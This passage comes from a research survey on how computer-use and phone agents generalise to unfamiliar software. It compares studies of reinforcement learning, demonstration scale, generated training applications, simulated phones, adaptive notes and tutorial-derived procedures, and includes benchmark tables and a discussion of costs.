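| MobileGym++ (screen actions only) | 9.3 / 39.1 / 40.5 | 46.5 / 55.3 / 57.2 |
| AndroidWorld | 54.3 / 73.3 / 74.0 | 67.1 / 80.8 / 79.9 |
| MobileWorld | 12.8 / 39.3 / 38.5 | 35.9 / 48.7 / 50.4 |
| SPA-Bench (physical phones) | 25.5 / 48.9 / 48.9 | 31.9 / 57.4 / 59.6 |

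Reinforcement learning raised both models' scores on the two simulator benchmarks, which most resemble its training tasks, but had mixed effects elsewhere. Yan and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how closely the training and test environments match. The results support this conclusion, but the effects are small. On MobileGym, the gains of 2.4 and 2.8 points amount to six or seven of 256 tasks.

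The demonstrations produced far larger gains than reinforcement learning, even on physical phones that were not used in training. This does not show that supervised fine-tuning is better in general, because the demonstrations came from a stronger model and outnumbered the reinforcement learning tasks by more than 20 to one, and reinforcement learning started only after the easier improvements had been made. None of these studies compares the methods directly by giving both the same apps and computing budget, then testing both agents in apps that neither had used.

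### More demonstrations or more apps

*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) was the first large attempt to measure how performance changes with the number of demonstrations, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Li, Bishop and colleagues introduced the AndroidControl dataset and used it to fine-tune PaLM 2S, a language model that received each screen as a text list. They measured the share of individual steps on which the model chose the demonstrated action or an equivalent one.

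With only 100 demonstrations, the model's accuracy on tasks like those in training was within one point of its accuracy in unseen apps, because it had not yet learned much that was specific to the training apps. With 1,000 demonstrations, it got 57.6% of steps right on tasks like those in training and 51.1% in unseen apps. With all 13,604, it got 70.8% and 58.5%. More data helped in both settings, but the gap grew from 6.5 to 12.3 points between 1,000 demonstrations and the full set.

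The gap was smaller when the model also received an instruction for each step, such as "set the hours to 6". When trained on all the data, it got 83.2% of these steps right on familiar kinds of task and 78.5% in unseen apps. Much of the difficulty in a new app therefore seems to be working out the next step. In AnyAppBench, plans helped agents little in new apps, but the plans' author had not seen the apps, whereas the people who wrote the AndroidControl instructions were looking at the screen.

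Li and colleagues then estimated how much data a reliable agent would need. To complete 95% of five-step tasks, an agent has to get about 99% of steps right, since 0.99⁵ is roughly 0.95. Accuracy had risen linearly with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. Extending that line gave estimates of two million demonstrations for familiar kinds of task and 150 million for unfamiliar ones.

The second estimate is about 11,000 times the size of the largest training set in the study. It also assumes that errors are independent, that agents never recover from them and that one older model is typical of others. The estimate is less useful as a forecast of what current models need than as evidence that collecting more of the same data was an inefficient way to make agents work in new apps.

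The AndroidControl experiment increased the number of demonstrations and the variety of apps together. Yan and colleagues separated the two, much as Cobbe and colleagues had done with game levels. They kept the total at 2,000 recorded attempts and spread them over 15 to 53 apps, always including the same 15.

| Apps in training | Share of attempts in the original 15 | Success in the original 15 | Success in unseen apps |
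|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 73.7% | 60.7% |
| 53 | 39.1% | 71.4% | 67.5% |

The gap shrank from 13.0 to 3.9 points, although the total amount of training data did not increase and the amount from the original apps fell by more than half. The agent's score on those apps dropped by only 2.3 points. AndroidWorld scores in the same study have standard deviations of about 2 to 4 points across runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Some of the added apps may also closely resemble the unseen ones, in which case part of the gain would come from which apps were added, not just how many.

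## Varied training software and adaptation to new applications

Attempts to close the generalisation gap also test explanations for it. If practice in more varied software helps an agent in programs it has never used, narrow training was part of the problem. If giving an agent a manual helps without any change to its weights, the agent lacked knowledge. But a remedy can work for a reason its designers did not intend, so we need to know what else changed to interpret the result.

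### Generating 182 applications

Varied training requires many programs, and real ones are slow to prepare. *SoftwareGym* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead used AI models to write 182 new desktop applications in twelve categories, including spreadsheets, mail clients, code editors and music players.

For each category, one model writes a specification of everything the program should do, starting from what a mature product of that type offers. Other models then design several interfaces for the same specification. Without further rules, these designs are nearly identical. When Jin and colleagues asked only for ten different layouts, they scored 4.9 out of 100 for structural variety, and every category contained at least two designs with exactly the same structure.

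The full method forces the designs apart in two steps. First, any two designs must differ in at least two of four respects: navigation, the arrangement of the screen, the way of browsing items, and the position of the action buttons. Second, a program reduces each design to a tree of windows, regions, panels and controls, ignoring text, colours and fonts. It finds E, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one tree into another, and computes

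d = min(1, E / n),

where n is the number of nodes in the larger tree. If any two designs have a d below 0.60, the system redraws the design that is least distinct from the rest. Two trees with 50 nodes each therefore need at least 30 edits between them. With both steps, the variety score rises to 83.6.

A coding model then builds each design, and a separate agent tests its functions with a mouse and keyboard. The coding model repairs whatever fails. The first versions passed 54.9% of these tests on average, and the third versions 91.5%. In a comparison on 36 applications, repairs guided by the tests raised the pass rate from 50.4% to 83.1%, while repairs based on the source code alone left it at 48.8%.

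### From generated programs to real ones

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on recordings of successful work in these applications. They then tested it on 244 OSWorld tasks in eight real programs that had supplied none of the training data. The share of tasks it completed at least once in three attempts (Pass@3) rose from 41.39% to 56.97%.

They also trained a second copy on recordings from OSWorld's own programs and a third on both sets. Each single-source set had 3,715 recordings before they removed overlong examples. The table also includes results on SoftwareGym-Bench, a set of 120 tasks in twelve of the generated applications. Each cell gives Pass@3 and then the average score of a single attempt.

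| Training data | OSWorld | SoftwareGym-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% / 28.4% | 25.8% / 14.4% |
| OSWorld's programs | 61.5% / 48.1% | 33.3% / 20.8% |
| SoftwareGym | 57.0% / 46.8% | 40.0% / 26.7% |
| Both | 58.6% / 47.1% | 47.5% / 32.5% |

Practice in generated software raised single-attempt scores on OSWorld by 18.4 points, almost as much as the 19.7 points gained from recordings of OSWorld's own programs. The gap was wider at Pass@3, where the gains were 15.6 and 20.1 points.

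The middle two rows also come close to the experiment missing for Tran and colleagues' phone apps, in which one agent is trained on each group of programs. Each model did better than the other in the software it had practised in, so unfamiliarity affects performance separately from difficulty. However, the leads in a single attempt are small, at 1.3 points on OSWorld and 5.8 on SoftwareGym-Bench, and separate runs of the same model vary by several points.

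On OSWorld's Pass@3, the model with OSWorld practice solved 11 more tasks than the SoftwareGym model. It solved 13 more in spreadsheets and slides but two fewer across the other six programs. The SoftwareGym model improved only from 13 to 15 of the 47 spreadsheet tasks. It seems to have learned little about spreadsheets during training, because it also solved only one of the ten tasks in a generated spreadsheet program, one fewer than before training. Its small gain on OSWorld's spreadsheet tasks may therefore not be a failure to transfer.

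OSWorld's eight programs were new to the SoftwareGym model, but all of them have counterparts among the twelve categories of generated software it trained on. Jin and colleagues estimate that these counterparts reproduce about 79% of the real programs' individual functions. For instance, the model had practised finding and replacing text in several different layouts, and could then do it in a new one. The model did generalise to new programs, but the study doesn't test it on a kind of program that was missing from training.

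It also doesn't show that 182 applications are better than a dozen. To test that, the researchers would have to compare training on the same number of recordings spread over few or many generated programs, as Yan and colleagues did with phone apps. Some of the gain may also come from habits the model could have learned in any software, such as using the harness's action format correctly. The model trained on both sources had twice as much data, so its gain may come from the amount of data rather than the combination.

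### Whether the test applications were new

The rise from 25.8% to 40.0% on SoftwareGym-Bench is weaker evidence of generalisation, because the twelve test applications come from the same library as the training recordings. Jin and colleagues call the result "in-domain" and do not say that they excluded those twelve from training. The model may therefore have been trained in all of them, though perhaps on other tasks.

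For models from other developers, the generated applications are almost certainly new. The next table gives their Pass@3 scores.

| Model | OSWorld, 244 tasks | SoftwareGym-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.8% | 74.2% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 67.6% | 35.0% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| DART-GUI-7B | 50.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 41.4% | 25.8% |

EvoCUA-8B, a specialised computer-use agent, scores 15 points higher than the general-purpose Qwen model on OSWorld but almost 7 points lower in the generated applications. GUI-OWL's ranking fell in a similar way on OpenComputer, but different teams produced its two scores. For EvoCUA-8B and Qwen, one team ran both tests with the same harness settings, so differences between teams can't explain the reversal. The new tasks contain deliberate distractors, such as similar items that the agent must leave alone, so the reversal could reflect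 trouble with distractors as well as with unfamiliar software. GPT-5.4 scores about the same on both benchmarks, as one would expect if its skill depends little on OSWorld's particular programs.

### From a simulated phone to a real one

*MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on simulated apps, then ran it on a physical phone to test whether what it had learned carried over. The MobileGym environment imitates an Android phone in a web browser, with 12 everyday apps and 16 system apps. It stores the simulated phone's whole state as structured text, so a researcher can reset, copy or check it exactly. Because the apps are simulated, no real messages or payments go out.

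Ten GRPO updates on 160 task templates raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on 256 other templates from 9.4% to 22.2%. The rate rose from 12.3% to 37.7% on tasks of moderate difficulty, but only from 0.3% to 1.2% on the hardest.

For the phone test, they sorted the 256 tasks by how often the model had passed each one in four simulated attempts before and after training. It had almost always failed 189 of them, both before and after. The other 67 were tasks it had passed reliably throughout, tasks on which training had clearly helped, and mixed cases. Eight of these were unsafe or impossible to reproduce on a real phone, which left 59.

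| The 59 selected tasks | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 33.9% | 76.7% | 42.8 points |
| Real phone | 32.2% | 72.9% | 40.7 points |

On a real phone, the trained model kept 95.1% of its gain from simulation. One task was to post in a Reddit community that requires a label on every post. The untrained model kept pressing the disabled Post button until it ran out of steps. The trained model found the missing label and finished the task.

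The gain of 40.7 points applies only to the selected tasks, many of which were chosen because training had helped with them in the simulator. If the eight excluded tasks behaved like the other 59, and the model kept failing the remaining 189, the gain on the phone over the whole test set would be about 11 points. Wu and colleagues tried 15 of those 189 on the phone, and the model failed all of them before and after training. But 15 is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 15 about one time in five. The researchers call the experiment an "existence proof" rather than a full study of transfer.

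The simulator imitates well-known apps and the phone runs the originals, so the agent had practised in software similar to what it met on the phone. The result shows that an agent can keep a skill despite small differences in layout, content and timing. It doesn't show how the agent would handle an app that nobody had imitated, or interruptions from advertisements and slow servers, which the simulator includes only if somebody adds them.

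### Learning after an agent meets a new app

Even very broad training will leave some apps out. Gu and colleagues had already shown in a few-shot test that brief practice in a new app helps a phone agent. *CoAdapt-GUI* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) repeats that setting but lets the agent change both its weights and a set of written notes as it practises.

Each note states when it applies, what procedure to follow, what can go wrong and how to check that the task is done. A filter first removes app names, button labels, coordinates and other details that might mislead the agent elsewhere from notes on apps it already knows. The agent starts with these filtered notes and attempts practice tasks in the new app. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, compares successful attempts with failed ones and proposes revisions to the notes. The system rates each version of the notes by how well the agent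 performs when using it.

Guo and colleagues update the weights with a form of GRPO that compares only attempts sharing the same task and the same notes. If some attempts at a task used good notes and others used bad ones, the actions taken with good notes would get credit for the notes.

The method was tested in two settings. In the first, the agent practises eight task instances in each of five new apps and is then tested on other instances of the same templates. The second uses a different model and 13 new apps, and its test templates differ from the practice ones. Results can be compared between rows of the table but not between columns.

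| What changes in the new app | Same templates as in practice | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and no notes | 27.1% | 38.6% |
| Nothing, but with notes from other apps | 28.8% | 43.3% |
| Weights only | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| Notes only | 35.0% | 48.1% |
| Notes and weights | 45.0% | 52.9% |

In the first setting, changing both the notes and the weights gives a success rate of 45.0%, compared with 37.5% for changing the weights alone. The new study did not rerun the weights-only test but used Gu and colleagues' published figure. The 7.5-point difference is also only three or four of the 48 test instances. Changing the notes alone adds about 8 points to the starting rate, changing the weights alone adds about 10, and changing both adds 18. The two changes may therefore correct mostly different failures, as one would expect if the agent lacks both knowledge of procedures and practice in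 carrying them out.

On new templates, by contrast, practice that changed only the agent's weights did not help with the new kinds of task, while revising the notes did. The agent that changed only its weights also had the notes from other apps, so its 40.0% should be compared with 43.3%. In the settings app, for instance, the agent practised turning Bluetooth on and off and was tested on Wi-Fi, and a written procedure for switches can cover both. However, Opus wrote the procedures, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger model's knowledge.

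Notes can also help reinforcement learning by producing successes it can learn from. In one run in the Chrome browser, every attempt failed for 11 rounds, so GRPO had no learning signal. In the twelfth round, a revised set of notes led to the first success.

The gains are much smaller in kinds of app the agent hasn't trained on. When it had trained on other apps in the same Google Play category, notes and weights together raised success on new templates from 47.2% to 70.4%. In apps from other categories, such as maps and recipes, success rose only from 29.4% to 34.3%, a difference of two or three attempts out of 51.

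### Manuals and tested procedures

Giving an agent a manual tests more directly whether it lacks knowledge, because the model's weights need not change. Fu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *TutorialGUI* on 169 tasks in six specialist programs: KAlgebra for mathematics, ChimeraX for molecular structures, GRASS GIS for maps, Lean 4 for formal proofs, Celestia for astronomy and TeXstudio for typesetting.

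A model first reads the official tutorials and extracts knowledge cards, which state facts such as what a parameter means, and skills, which are procedures. Each skill has a goal, required conditions, adjustable values, steps and an expected effect.

Tutorials are written for people and often omit steps, so an agent tests each procedure in the real program, and another model compares the result with the expected effect. The system fills in missing steps, allows up to three attempts and discards procedures that fail every time. It then looks for procedures that could come before or after each working one, and for neighbouring functions that work similarly. In ChimeraX, a procedure for making a molecule's surface solid leads to one for making it transparent and another for showing it as dots. New procedures have to pass the same test. This expansion increased the library from 467 working procedures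 to 997.

When an agent receives a task, it picks at most two skills and one card to read. With this help, the average success rate over the six programs rose from 19.9% to 48.2% for GPT-5.5, from 9.2% to 24.3% for Kimi-K2.5, and from 30.4% to 45.3% for Qwen3.8-Max. The mean gain was 19.45 percentage points.

The tests with GPT-5.5 show which part of the material helps.

| What GPT-5.5 could consult | Average success |
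|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.9% |
| Passages retrieved from the tutorials | 24.6% |
| Cards and untested skills | 25.9% |
| Cards and tested skills from the tutorials | 29.9% |
| Cards only | 32.4% |
| All tested skills, without cards | 41.1% |
| Cards and all tested skills | 48.2% |

The tutorials added less than 5 points. Most of the gain depended on procedures that a model had discovered by using the program. The cards alone also did better than the cards combined with skills from the tutorials, even when those skills had been tested. In GRASS GIS, success was 31.4% with the cards alone and 8.8% with the tested skills added. The agent may have followed a procedure that worked but did not suit the task. Success in GRASS GIS reached 49.0% with the larger library, which was more likely to contain a suitable procedure.

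Qwen3.8-Max did the extraction and exploration for all three agents. GPT-5.5 and Kimi may have gained partly from the experience of a model that was already better at these programs. But Qwen gained 15 points from its own explorations, so learning from a stronger model cannot explain all of the improvement.

Missing knowledge explains many more failures in some programs than in others. GPT-5.5 went from 12.9% to 80.7% in KAlgebra, but only from one task in 26 to two in Lean 4, where writing a formal proof is hard even for someone who knows the editor well. In GRASS GIS, the library helped GPT-5.5 a lot, but Qwen's score dropped from 17.6% to 14.7%. Both agents had access to the same information, so agents also differ in how well they choose and apply it.

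Training can still produce better results. Fu and colleagues list a published average of 55.2% on the same six programs for ScaleCUA, a trained agent with only nine billion parameters. That score comes from a different test procedure, so the comparison is approximate.

### One agent in four unfamiliar programs

The best evidence for broad transfer comes from tasks that have little to do with office software. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) entered four computer-vision competitions with a single agent, which used Gemini Flash models with one harness and one system prompt. They built a new program for each competition, and the agent operated it with a mouse and keyboard.

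| Competition and task | Place | Help built into the program |
|---|---|---|
| VLNVerse: move through a 3D scene to a described place | 6th | Buttons and keys for moving the camera |
| DialNav: reach a place by asking a guide for directions | 3rd | A second model that acts as the guide, with access to the destination and a map |
| OpenSUN3D: mark the part of a 3D scan to use for an action | 1st | Two models that propose and outline regions |
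| MeViSv2-Text: mark the objects in a video that fit a description | 2nd | A model that outlines clicked objects and tracks them |

In OpenSUN3D, the agent had to find and click parts as small as a drawer handle. It scored 25.9 on the stricter of the two accuracy measures, against 21.5 for the best other entry. In VLNVerse, it ended within three metres of the target in 87.3% of attempts, against 90.7% for the best other entry. These are strong results for an agent not tuned for any of the competitions.

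The built-in models contributed to the agent's scores. In OpenSUN3D, one of them had been trained on the dataset that supplies the competition's tasks. The agent decided where to look, which regions to select and which outlines to keep, but it did not have to draw the outlines. Aggarwal and Welleck never ran the agent without these models, so the size of their contribution to each score is unknown. VLNVerse is the clearest test of the agent's own skill, because its program offers little more than camera controls.

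Using the screen and using direct text commands for the same operations gave scores within 4 points of each other, and the screen scored higher in two of the four competitions. Operating the new screens was therefore not a major obstacle, even though the agent could not have practised on them.

But these screens were made for an agent. The developers chose the controls, wrote instructions for them and gave both to the model. Agents in Gao's tests of web components also did far better when the controls were explicit or the instructions explained them. An accounting program from another company comes without such help. The competitions do show that an agent's ability to look around, point accurately and respond to what it sees can extend well beyond the software it learned on. This would be hard to explain if the agent had only memorised routines.

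### Costs and remaining problems

The methods require very different things from whoever uses them.

| Method | Reported cost | What it needs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated applications (SoftwareGym) | About $71 and four hours per application, plus training | Models that can build and test software | Kinds of program outside the twelve categories |
| Simulated phone (MobileGym) | Three GPUs for ten training updates | Imitations of the target apps | The hardest tasks and unmodelled interruptions |
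| Notes and weights (CoAdapt-GUI) | 9–10 GPU-hours per new app | Practice tasks, automatic grading and a way to reset the app | Apps unlike any the agent knows |
| Tested tutorials (TutorialGUI) | About 20 million tokens per program | Tutorials and a safe copy of the program | Tasks that are hard for reasons other than the software |
| Custom-built programs | Not reported | A developer for each kind of task | Software that nobody has adapted for agents |

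SoftwareGym's 182 applications cost $71 each, or roughly $13,000 in total. A developer pays that once, and the training may help the agent with every program it uses later. CoAdapt-GUI and TutorialGUI have to be run again for each new program, which is reasonable for one that a company uses every day but not for a website that someone visits once. Ordinary users also lack the verifiers that CoAdapt-GUI needs for its practice tasks. An agent that experiments in a live account could send real messages or delete real files.

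An agent adapted to one program may also need to be adapted again when the program changes. If an update moves a menu, a tested procedure in the library that opens that menu will fail, and the problem will go undetected until somebody runs the procedure again. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues tested their agents on a later version of the same software, so how long the gains last is still unknown.
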